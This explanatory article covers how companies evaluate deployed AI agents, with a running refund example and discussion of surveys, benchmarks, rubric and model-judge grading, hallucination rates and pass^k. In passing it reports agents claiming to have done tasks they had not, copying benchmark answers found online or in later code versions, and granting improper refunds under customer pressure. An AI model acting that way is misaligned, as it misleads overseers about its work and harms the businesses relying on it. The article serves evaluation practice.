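# Evaluating deployed AI agents in enterprises on task success, cost and harmful output

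## What an enterprise agent is and how companies judge one today

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling software tools. The model only produces text, so other software reads some of that text as instructions, runs the requested programs and returns the results to the model, which then writes the next instruction. Companies use agents to serve customers, search and summarise documents, write code and update internal records. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey of 1,340 people, 57% of respondents had agents in production, and customer service was the most common main use, at 26.5%. LangChain sells tools for building and testing agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so adoption across the whole economy is probably lower.

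Judging an agent is harder than testing ordinary software because the same request can lead to different steps on different runs, and some of those steps move money or change records.

### One refund, from message to reply

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, outlines a test in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The version below adds some invented details.

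A customer tells an online shop that her $80 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model her message, the shop's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model first outputs a tool call, which is an instruction to other software. It calls `verify_identity` with her email address and order number. The harness runs the call against the customer database, gets a match, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then calls `fetch_policy`, which returns the shop's rule that customers can get a refund on damaged goods within 30 days. Next, it calls `process_refund` for $80, then `send_confirmation`. After these four tool calls, the model writes a reply telling the customer that her money is on its way.

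The trajectory is the full record of these steps, including every tool call and its result. The reply alone leaves out most of what happened. An agent that skipped the identity check and paid $80 to a stranger could send the same polite message. Even the trajectory may not show whether the task was done, since an agent can write that it has done something it has not. Anthropic therefore separates the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the company's systems at the end. For the kettle, the outcome is whether the payments database holds a processed refund and the support ticket is closed.

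The shop will eventually want guardrails, which are separate checks that can block or change an agent's input, output or tool calls. One guardrail might stop any `process_refund` call above $100 and pass the case to an employee. This is a line of ordinary code and does the same thing every time. Another might scan the reply for insults or a different customer's address before it goes out. This check is usually a model, and it will miss some harmful text and block some harmless text.

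The model, prompts, tools, guardrails and human checks together make up the configuration, which is what a company tests. If the shop raises the refund limit to $500, rewrites the agent's instructions or moves to a newer model, it has a new configuration, and earlier test results describe the old one.

### Three questions, and why a public score does not settle them

The shop needs to know whether the agent did the task, produced a result worth the cost, and kept harmful output from reaching people. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an agent that refused every refund would be cheap and rarely offend anyone but would be useless, while granting every refund would please most customers and lose the shop money.

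Model vendors publish benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of tasks graded in a fixed way. Each score applies to a particular model in a particular harness, on tasks other than the company's own, so the model with the highest score may not be the best one for the company's work.

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four commercial agent products, in 14 combinations. Its 94 tasks came from seven companies that use agents in their main business, and included picking six candidates for interview from 24 résumés and choosing the cheapest set of circuit boards that meets a specification. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent product, and 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, a difference of 11 points on the same tasks. Scores also varied by type of work, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.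 Each of those two domains had only 11 tasks, so the scores are imprecise, and stronger models have come out since. But a few unusual tasks are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap, and a company planning to screen job applicants would learn little from the average score.

The grading can also differ from what the company wants. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in the public benchmark τ²-bench on which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark marked the attempt as a failure, but Anthropic thinks the model found a better solution for the customer. An airline might well consider it a failure too. The right grade depends on the company's own definition of success. No public score includes that definition, or the company's wage costs, refund limits or the behaviour of its guardrails.

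The work required to replace only an agent's model is further evidence that the rest of the configuration matters. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had swapped the model in a live system within the past year. Among those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% said more than a month, and only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. Anthropic argues that teams with a good set of tests can upgrade in days, while others need weeks. Anthropic benefits when customers upgrade quickly, but its argument is plausible because teams without tests have to find out by hand what the new model broke.

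### Tests before release and measurement in live use

Companies collect evidence about an agent at two different times, and the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses.

Before release, a team runs the agent on prepared tasks in a copy of its systems where no real money moves. The kettle request becomes a test case with a known right answer: the agent checks the customer's identity, processes a refund of at most $100, and closes the ticket, all within ten turns of conversation. The team can run the case fifty times, change one sentence in the instructions, and run it fifty times more. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is fewer than many teams think they need. The weakness of this method is that teams rarely write tests for unusual requests before a customer makes one, such as asking for half a refund as store credit and half on an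 expired card.

When an agent handles real cases in live use, teams often have no correct answer to check its work against. If it wrongly refuses a refund, the only sign might be that the customer never comes back. Teams monitor logs and complaints, have people grade a sample of trajectories, or run A/B tests, in which they give different customers different versions of the agent and compare the results.

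Logging is far more common than either kind of evaluation. In LangChain's survey, 89% of respondents had some way to observe what their agents do, while 52.4% ran tests on prepared cases and 37.3% evaluated live performance. Among those with agents in production, 44.8% evaluated live performance and 22.8% did not evaluate at all. Ren and Ahn (2026) complain in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* that most evaluation is a one-off benchmark run or a look at some logs, and that the conclusions are never fed back into the agent.

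Agents that pass a company's internal tests can still fail in use. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August 2026 VentureBeat survey with 140 respondents. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% said that within the past year at least one agent or language-model feature had passed internal testing and then caused a failure that customers saw. The 61% includes any organisation with at least one such failure, however many agents or features it released, so it does not measure how often tested agents fail.

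### What companies actually do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful account of current practice. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and six in pilots, and they ran an online survey of people who build agents. The survey drew 306 valid responses, and the main results are based on the 86 that described a system in production or in a pilot.

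Every question was optional, and the questions about evaluation came in a second part that respondents could decline. So the headline percentages rest on quite different numbers of people, none of them close to 306:

| Practice | Share | Who answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents, who could pick several methods |
| Another model checks the output | 52% | the same 31 |
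| Fixed rules check the output | 42% | the same 31 |
| Team has compared the agent with a non-agent alternative | 39% | survey respondents; the exact figure, 38.7%, matches 12 of 31 |
| Agent runs at most ten steps before it needs input | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| Team has no benchmark set of its own | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% is 23 of 31 respondents. Even if the 31 were a random sample of all teams with live agents, the margin of error would be around 15 percentage points either way. The paper's abstract says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's quality and were not asked which one they relied on most. Their answers support only the weaker claim that human checking is the most widely used method in this group.

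The 52% needs a similar correction. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share using a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output. But the questionnaire's category of model-based methods also included having a model answer several times and comparing the answers, estimating a model's confidence, and attacking the system with another model. The share using model judges may well be lower. Few teams seem to trust these methods on their own, which is reasonable because model judges make errors too. About 12 of the 16 respondents with model-based checks also had people checking. In the interviews, every team with a model judge also used human review, typically by sending low-confidence answers to an expert and checking a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

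The paper reports the number of steps "before human intervention", but the survey question was about how many steps can run until the system needs input from its user. In the refund case, the user is the customer. If she had forgotten her order number, the agent would have stopped to ask for it, and her answer would have counted as user input even though no employee of the shop was involved. The 68% is therefore good evidence that most of these agents work in short runs (47% stop after four steps or fewer), but weak evidence that a supervisor intervenes every ten steps.

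The interviews show more clearly how companies supervise their agents. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the main stages and left the agent to work within each one. An AI agent for insurance, for example, always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Six teams let their agents read data but not change it. One of these agents diagnoses failures in computer systems and proposes a plan, which a human engineer then carries out. The refund agent has more freedom than these six, since it deals directly with a customer and pays out money without anyone's approval. Among the surveyed systems, 52% mainly served a company's own employees and 40% served outside customers. Several interviewed teams said they had started with employees because mistakes there are less serious.

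Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Of the other five, four built one from existing material, such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts label everything from scratch. The teams without one gave mostly practical reasons. Regulated fields have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company selling voice agents found that its clients' tools and dialogue differed too much for a single test set to work for all of them. The insurance agent's errors come to light only later, through a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

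Although 80% of respondents named higher productivity as a reason for building their agent, only 39% had compared it with the software or staff it was meant to replace. Another 26% said that no meaningful alternative existed. In other cases, the old process combined people, documents and ageing programs, and nobody had measured it as a whole. Among those who did compare, 83% preferred the agent, but they were judging agents they had built themselves.

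Pan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample, which they recruited through their professional networks, events and an online course connected with Berkeley, and social media. The interviewed teams are concentrated in the Americas, and company policies limited who could talk. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates". The study also includes systems that reached users but excludes those that companies abandoned, so it probably makes the average company look more successful with agents than it is.

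### What has changed since

Several later surveys are larger, but vendors or trade publications ran most of them and they asked different questions, so their results can't be combined to show a trend. LangChain's is the closest in method. Among organisations that evaluate their agents, it found that 59.8% use human review and 53.3% use model judges. It opened less than three weeks after Pan and colleagues closed theirs, so it is more a cross-check on the same period than a follow-up. In both surveys, people and models each do a lot of the grading. The gap between human review and model judges differs between the surveys, but that may be noise because Pan and colleagues had only 31 answers.

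The closest thing to a follow-up for 2026 is the VentureBeat survey series. Plumb reports that among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval of changes to live systems for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. The share that already let some changes through on automated test results alone, or were building towards it, fell from 75% to 56%. Such large changes in one month are suspicious. The two waves had separate groups of self-selected readers, and the August group included more people with the final say on purchases. That difference does not explain the whole fall, which also appears among those buyers alone (88% to 61%). The safest reading is that human approval had not started to disappear by the summer of 2026.

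Other evidence from the year is consistent with this. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 developers and technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey found that use of agents had risen sharply over the year, while most organisations still limited their autonomy. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of DBS Bank, where chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos and people remain responsible for the final analysis. If staff review only the finished memo, the agents' run before human review is far longer than the ten steps most of Pan's respondents described. Lorica warns that most published results of this kind come from vendors or from the companies themselves.

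Measurement does not seem to have caught up. Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved their product. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. Twelve of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) said they begin with a "vibe check", trying the product and seeing whether it feels right.

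*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the largest of these surveys, which covered 2,050 IT and engineering staff in ten countries. Splunk ran the survey and has an interest in the results because it sells monitoring software. Sixty-two per cent of respondents frequently relied on agents to work out why their systems had failed, and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. Yet 58% said they could reliably catch an agent inventing an answer. If all respondents were asked both questions, at least 14% said they could reliably catch invented answers even though they could not measure output quality.

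## Deciding whether a task was done correctly

A success rate depends on what the company counts as success and who grades the work. Two teams can run the same agent on the same tasks and report very different rates because one checks the database and the other reads the agent's reply. Software can compare a database record or a short answer with the correct one. Longer work, such as a credit memo or a floor plan, needs a person or another model to judge it, and their mistakes carry over into the success rate.

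### Comparing the end state with the right one

For an agent that changes records, the cheapest test compares the company's systems after the run with the state a correct run would leave. In the kettle example, that state is one $80 refund and a closed ticket. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists one such test, EnterpriseOps-Gym from the software company ServiceNow, on the page for its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. EnterpriseOps-Gym runs agents through tasks in eight business domains and grades the final state of the databases.

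This comparison gives the same result every time, but it covers only the database. An agent could process the refund, tell the customer that it had refused, and still pass. An agent can also pass by doing nothing when the request should be refused. If a customer asks for a refund six months after delivery, the correct end state is an unchanged database, so an agent that crashed on the first message would pass. A team can measure how much this inflates scores by running a program that does nothing on the whole test set and using its score as the baseline for the others.

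The answer key can also be wrong. τ-bench Airline is an earlier version of the flight-booking test in which Opus 4.5 found its loophole. The agent under test talks to a customer played by a model, and looks up and changes bookings while following the airline's written policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited its 50 tasks and judged 25 of them flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for instance by expecting the agent to make a cancellation that the policy did not allow. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The remaining eight had database or grading errors, such as an upgrade tool that changed the price of a booking but not the cabin. An earlier audit by a team at Amazon flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are among these 25.

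Removing the 25 flawed tasks raised the average probability that a model succeeds on five attempts in a row from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. This implies that the models succeeded five times in a row on the flawed tasks only about 1.6% of the time, as one would expect if the answer key required the wrong action.

The corrected figure may be somewhat too high, though. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, and the model judges they used looked only at failed runs. This procedure finds errors that make a good agent fail but misses those that let a bad agent pass. A company auditing its own test set should read a sample of the passing runs as well as the tasks that every configuration fails, which are the most likely to have a bad answer key.

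### Matching a reference answer

Some tasks end in a label, a number or a name, and the grader only has to compare it with an expert's answer. *EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) describes a bank workflow of this kind, in which a system sorts the bank's internal controls into compliant, partially compliant and non-compliant. The paper, written by employees of Citigroup, Ernst & Young and NVIDIA, proposes a method for evaluating a particular use of AI in a particular firm.

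Matching works well for labels but less well for numbers, because someone has to decide how much error to accept. Kirgis and colleagues cite the benchmark CORE-Bench, where too narrow a range of accepted values understated the accuracy of Opus 4.5 by 17%. Reference answers also go out of date. Over half the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test of agents that browse the web, changed in some way within a year. Similarly, a shop that tests its agent on questions about delivery times will have to update its reference answers whenever it changes courier.

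### Checking claims against permitted sources

A ten-page memo has no single right answer, but a grader can check each factual sentence in it against the documents that the agent was supposed to use. The hallucination rate is the share that fails this check:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{factual sentences that the permitted sources do not support}}{\text{all factual sentences}}$$

Headings, questions and explicit recommendations do not count as factual. A true sentence that the model remembered from its training counts as a hallucination if the permitted sources do not contain it, because a reviewer at the bank could not trace it. The measure covers only whether those sources support a sentence, so a sentence that accurately repeats an error in a company filing passes.

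Evaluators need to state the denominator when they report the rate of unsupported sentences. Ali and colleagues describe the rate as a share of factual sentences, but their formula divides by all sentences. If a memo has 50 sentences, of which 40 are factual and two are unsupported, the rate is 5% by their description and 4% by their formula. A sentence can also hold several claims ("revenue rose 12% to $4 billion on higher exports"), and one unsupported claim makes the whole sentence count as unsupported. Counting individual claims is more exact but slower, so Ali and colleagues count sentences and suggest checking the result against a claim-by-claim count on a small subset.

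A memo with a hallucination rate of zero can still be useless, for example if it leaves out everything difficult. Two further measures cover part of the gap:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{cited passages that the citing paragraph actually uses}}{\text{all cited passages}}$$

$$\text{key-element capture} = \frac{\text{elements on the expert's list that the output contains}}{\text{all elements on the expert's list}}$$

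Citation precision has a strict version and a lenient one, which counts a citation as used if the paragraph reflects any part of the cited passage. For key-element capture, an expert first lists what a competent memo must contain. For the section on how a borrower will repay a loan, the list might include the accounting periods behind the figures and a comparison of the company's free cash flow with its scheduled repayments. A system could capture every element by writing down everything it found, so Ali and colleagues also measure the irrelevance rate, the share of sentences that do not contribute to the section.

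They report results from a pilot at a large bank, which they do not name. Analysts uploaded company filings, broker research and internal financial data, and the system drafted one of 13 sections of a credit memo, with citations, for the analyst to edit. A separate step then checked the draft against the bank's credit policy. This is a drafting assistant and has much less freedom than the refund agent, but an agent that writes documents needs the same measurements. Human graders scored the drafts:

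| Measure | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination rate | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Citation precision (lenient) | 88% | 76% |
| Key-element capture | 99% | 96% |
| Irrelevance rate | 23% | 28% |
| Share of policy breaches and omissions that the checking step caught | 80% | 95% |

The bank did not record how many memos or sentences the graders checked, so the comparison between the models is very hard to interpret. Suppose the graders read 125 factual sentences from each model. The two hallucination rates would then represent two and four unsupported sentences, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.4% to 5.7% and 1.3% to 7.9%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,250 sentences from each model, the counts would be 20 and 40, and the difference would probably be real. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the sample sizes are missing. They also report that the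 graders did not always work blind and that nobody documented whether the two models ran with the same prompts and tools. The pilot shows that a bank can collect these numbers, but it is weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 writes more faithful memos than Llama 4.

Even a precise rate of 1.6% would be easy to misread, because it is the share of sentences that are unsupported, and the bank relies on the whole memo. If errors are independent, a memo with 50 factual sentences has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.984^50) of containing at least one unsupported sentence. At 3.2% per sentence, the chance is about 80%.

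Errors are probably not independent, since a document missing a page will produce several unsupported sentences at once. A rate of 1.6% means an average of 0.8 unsupported sentences per 50-sentence memo, however they are spread. If they always came in groups of four, only 20% of memos would contain any. To avoid guessing how errors cluster, a company can also report the share of memos with no unsupported sentences, which its graders can count from the same data.

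The hallucination rate also misses errors of judgement. For example, the bank's instructions forbid the system to present an undrawn credit line as a source of repayment. A draft could break this rule while quoting the size of the credit line correctly from a filing, and every sentence would pass the hallucination check. Only the policy check could catch the error, and with Gemini 2.5 that check missed one in five breaches or omissions.

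### Scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that the work must meet, which a grader checks one at a time. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, uses rubrics to grade 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach is personal data under European law, while working in a file system that also holds documents from an unrelated client. Each criterion is a self-contained fact, and a model checks whether the answer contains it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, think a model is a reasonable grader here because the criteria leave little room for interpretation. They are less sure that the tasks resemble ordinary work, because the makers revised them to be harder for models.

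Rubrics show where the work fell short, but adding up the criteria can hide a serious error. An agent that reviews a contract might meet 19 of 20 criteria and score 95% despite missing an unlimited liability clause. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of a test from the legal AI company Harvey, partly addresses this problem. Three judges grade each piece of legal work criterion by criterion, and a material hallucination cancels all credit, even if the work meets every criterion. A company can apply the same rule to any error it would never accept, such as a payment to the wrong person.

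A rubric also reflects what its author thought of in advance, so excellent work that takes an unexpected approach can score badly.

### Asking whether the work matches a professional's

An evaluator can show experts the agent's work next to a professional's and ask which is better, instead of listing criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, did this for 44 occupations. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, a finished product and usually some reference files. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and people, spending over an hour on each comparison.

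GDPval results are usually reported as the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied. In the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, 47.6%. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These seem to be the most recent official scores, since the benchmark tables on OpenAI's September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, don't include GDPval.

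Counting ties as successes makes sense for a company that only needs work as good as it gets now, but it can hide differences in win rates. Brand and Burnham report that one version of GPT-5.2 scored 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, while another scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties. The win rates differed by ten points, although the overall scores differed by only three.

The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, applies a similar standard to freelance work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real projects in 23 fields, which in total took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the paid freelancer's, and the share of projects that pass is the automation rate. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor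 Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% at the benchmark's release, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The current record is 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports for its own model. The same page gives 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. The kind of work explains this gap better than project length does. GDPval tasks mostly involve documents, spreadsheets and slides, while Remote Labor Index projects more often involve animations, 3D models and music. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects are also longer, at 29 hours on average, but the Center for AI Safety found that an agent's success rate on them stays flat or rises slightly as the human hours go up, so length is probably not the main reason. GDPval is therefore more relevant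 to a company that wants an agent to write price quotes, and the Remote Labor Index to one that commissions product videos.

Both tests differ from a whole job in that the agent receives all the information it needs at the start, delivers once, and can't ask what the client meant. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval tasks when they got less context, so agents may well perform worse in an ordinary office, where working out what someone wants can take half the effort.

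GDPval-AA is a separate benchmark from Artificial Analysis that uses GDPval's tasks but compares models' work with that of other models. Each model gets an Elo rating, which rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. The margin of error is about 26 points either way, so the gaps are too small to rank these three reliably. The ratings also don't measure whether a professional's client would accept the work, because no professional's work is in the comparison.

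### How far experts agree

Experts often disagree about the same piece of work. In GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time. Some agreement would occur even if both graders guessed, and Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader chooses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means the graders agree on every case, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict.

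For example, in the two audits of τ-bench Airline, Kirgis's team and Amazon's gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks, so p_o is 0.82. Kirgis's team called 50% of the tasks flawed and Amazon's 48%. By chance, they would both say "flawed" on 0.50 × 0.48 of the tasks and both say "sound" on 0.50 × 0.52, for a total of 0.50. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. Both teams were careful and had the policy and the answer key, but their kappa is just above the 0.6 that Ali and colleagues require before a measurement can count towards a decision. Ali and colleagues say that if kappa is below 0.6, the company should rewrite the grading instructions and grade again.

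Kappa is especially useful when errors are rare, because raw agreement can be high even if graders disagree about which items are errors. Suppose two graders read the same 100 sentences and each marks two as unsupported, but only one sentence is marked by both. They agree on 98 of the 100 sentences, but kappa is only 0.49. With hallucination rates as low as 1.6%, a bank that reports "98% agreement between graders" may have graders who disagree about most of the sentences that at least one of them marked as unsupported.

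GDPval's overall scores still have some value despite an agreement rate of 71%, because much of the disagreement averages out over 220 tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model. But at that rate, one expert's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence. Blinding was also imperfect. Graders could sometimes guess which model had done the work, since Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

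### Model judges and how to correct them

An hour of expert time per comparison is too expensive for a company that wants to grade thousands of outputs, so many companies use a model judge. Patwardhan and colleagues trained one for GDPval that agreed with human graders 66% of the time, only five points less often than the humans agreed with each other. They still recommend grading by human experts. A judge can have acceptable average agreement and still be biased in one direction, and grading more outputs does not correct that bias.

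The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would. It tuned the judge on four earlier configurations until its pass rate matched the 3.3% that human evaluators had given them. But the judge passed far too many projects from newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where humans passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans passed 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order (the rank correlation with human scores was 0.90), so it could help a team choose between two models. But a team using it to decide whether an agent was good enough to release would have greatly overestimated the agent's success rate.

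In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model and made the picture separately with an image generator. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the problem. The Center for AI Safety argues that judges fail at this because they are bad at operating the same professional software as the agents they grade.

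The judges in the τ-bench audit were also too lenient towards the agents. Kirgis and colleagues used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify each failure as the agent's fault or the test's. GPT-5 attributed the failure to the test on 35 of the 50 tasks, and the human audit supported 23 of these. Sonnet 4.5 did so on 33 tasks, and the audit supported 24. Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct, because Amazon's team had independently flagged three of the 12 tasks on which the audit did not support GPT-5. But a company that let either judge remove "unfair" tests would probably lose several fair ones and raise its agent's score.

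Model judges are also known to favor longer answers, answers from their own model, and whichever answer comes first. The last bias is easy to measure by swapping the order and checking whether the verdict changes. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko from April 2026 lists results for 27 models on such a test, and even the best changed its verdict 19.8% of the time. The figure is second-hand and comes from a test designed to expose the problem, so the rate on ordinary comparisons could be lower. A company can run every comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. To address a judge's preference for its own model's answers, it can use a judge from a different developer. Ali and colleagues found that one workflow at the bank had originally asked the model to score its own hallucinations, and they now treat such scores only as background information.

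Companies can also measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023 and Ali and colleagues recommend for companies, has the judge grade every output while humans grade a random sample of them:

$$\text{corrected rate} = J_{\text{all}} - (J_{\text{sample}} - H_{\text{sample}})$$

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 1,000 outputs (J_all). Humans also grade a sample of 100 of these, of which the judge passes 91% (J_sample) and the humans pass 82% (H_sample). The judge's pass rate on the sample is nine points too high, so the corrected estimate is J_all − (J_sample − H_sample) = 90% − 9% = 81%.

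The humans' figure of 82% is already free of the judge's bias, so the extra 900 grades can only help by reducing the margin of error. How much they reduce it depends on how closely the judge agrees with the humans on individual outputs. The humans' 100 grades alone give a margin of about 7.5 points either way. If the only disagreements are nine outputs that the judge passed and the humans failed, the correction cuts the margin to about 5.9 points, the same as around 160 human grades would give. If instead the judge wrongly passed 12 and wrongly failed three, the average gap is still nine points, but the margin is 7.6 points, so the extra grades don't reduce it.

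The correction works only if humans grade a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. The Center for AI Safety's judge had almost no bias on the older models, so subtracting that bias would have left GPT-5.5's score at nearly 18%. Each new configuration therefore needs its own human-graded sample. Any mistakes in the human grades also carry over into the corrected score. The method corrects only the average, so it can't identify which of the 900 outputs that no human read are bad.

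### Reading the trajectories

All of these methods grade what the agent produced. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should also study the agent's trajectories, a practice they call log analysis, because an agent can reach the same result in very different ways. Web-browsing agents have found a benchmark's answers online and copied them. Coding agents have found the fix they were supposed to write by looking in a later version of the same project. A support agent tested on last year's tickets could easily do something similar if it can search the archive that contains the solutions.

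Failures can be just as misleading. Kirgis and colleagues report that in some evaluations, errors in using tools account for at least half of failed tasks. In one test of hacking skills, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. A company that looked only at the success rate might pay for a better model instead of repairing a tool.

Trajectories also show how bad a failure was. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files as equal failures. Kirgis and colleagues examined one kind of failure on 13 of the sound airline tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes for something that the policy forbids. A model judge searched the trajectories for cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash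 and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The sample is small and both models are old, but an airline would care a great deal about a difference of that size, since customers will soon learn which arguments work.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) starts with deciding the purpose of the analysis, which might be as basic as checking that an evaluation worked as intended. Kirgis and colleagues give the same advice, because the purpose determines which mistakes matter. If a team wants to know whether its agent ever deletes a database, it can accept many false alarms, since a person can quickly check each one. If it wants to know how often the agent skips a step, false alarms and misses both distort the answer, so the team needs to compare the judge's labels with human labels on trajectories that it did not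 use to write the judge's instructions. The logs must also be complete, because a judge can't tell whether the refund agent broke a rule if they leave out the shop's instructions.

Once the labels are reliable, the team can compare failure rates between runs with and without a given label. Suppose the refund agent skips `fetch_policy` in 40 of 200 runs, and fails 20 of those 40 and 16 of the other 160. The failure rate is 50% when it skips the step and 10% when it does not. This does not prove that skipping the step causes the failures, because unusual requests might lead to both. The team could test this by changing the instructions so that the agent always fetches the policy, then running the same tasks again.

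The main objection is that nobody can read thousands of long trajectories, so a model has to do it, which brings back all the problems with model judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a record is much easier than doing the task. This is convincing for agents like the refund agent. Its tool calls and results are all text, so ordinary code can check whether the record contains a `verify_identity` call before the payment. The reply is less convincing for work like the bathroom design, where the evidence is inside a 3D file that the judge may not be able to inspect.

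## Whether the agent succeeds every time

Testing an agent once on each task gives a fair estimate of its average success rate, but one pass is weak evidence that it will pass the same task again. Suppose the refund agent has a 60% chance of handling any request correctly. It passes about 60 of 100 test cases, so the team releases it for the kinds of request it passed and leaves the rest to staff. The agent will still fail on about 40% of the requests it handles.

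Reruns in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) suggest that inconsistent results are common. On 50 tasks that already had a recorded result, the outcome changed on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. Recorded passes tended to score lower on the rerun, and recorded failures higher. These changes almost cancelled out, so they were not visible in the average score.

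### pass^k and pass@k

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure for this problem. pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If a team runs each task K times and c of those runs succeed, an unbiased estimate is:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{K}{k}$$

The top of the fraction counts the ways to pick k runs that all succeeded, and the bottom counts all the ways to pick k runs. If the refund agent gets the kettle case right in four of five runs, then six of the ten pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, and this method overestimates pass^2 on average. The team needs at least k runs of each task to use the unbiased formula.

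The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \text{average over tasks of } \binom{K-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{K}{k}$$

It suits work where someone can easily check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with automated tests. It would mislead the shop, because the first attempt at a refund already moves the money.

Some papers swap the names pass@k and pass^k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), for example, calls the share of τ-bench tasks that an agent solved on all eight tries "pass@8". Readers can usually work out which measure a paper reports, because pass@k is never lower than the success rate on one try and pass^k is never higher.

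### Two agents with the same success rate

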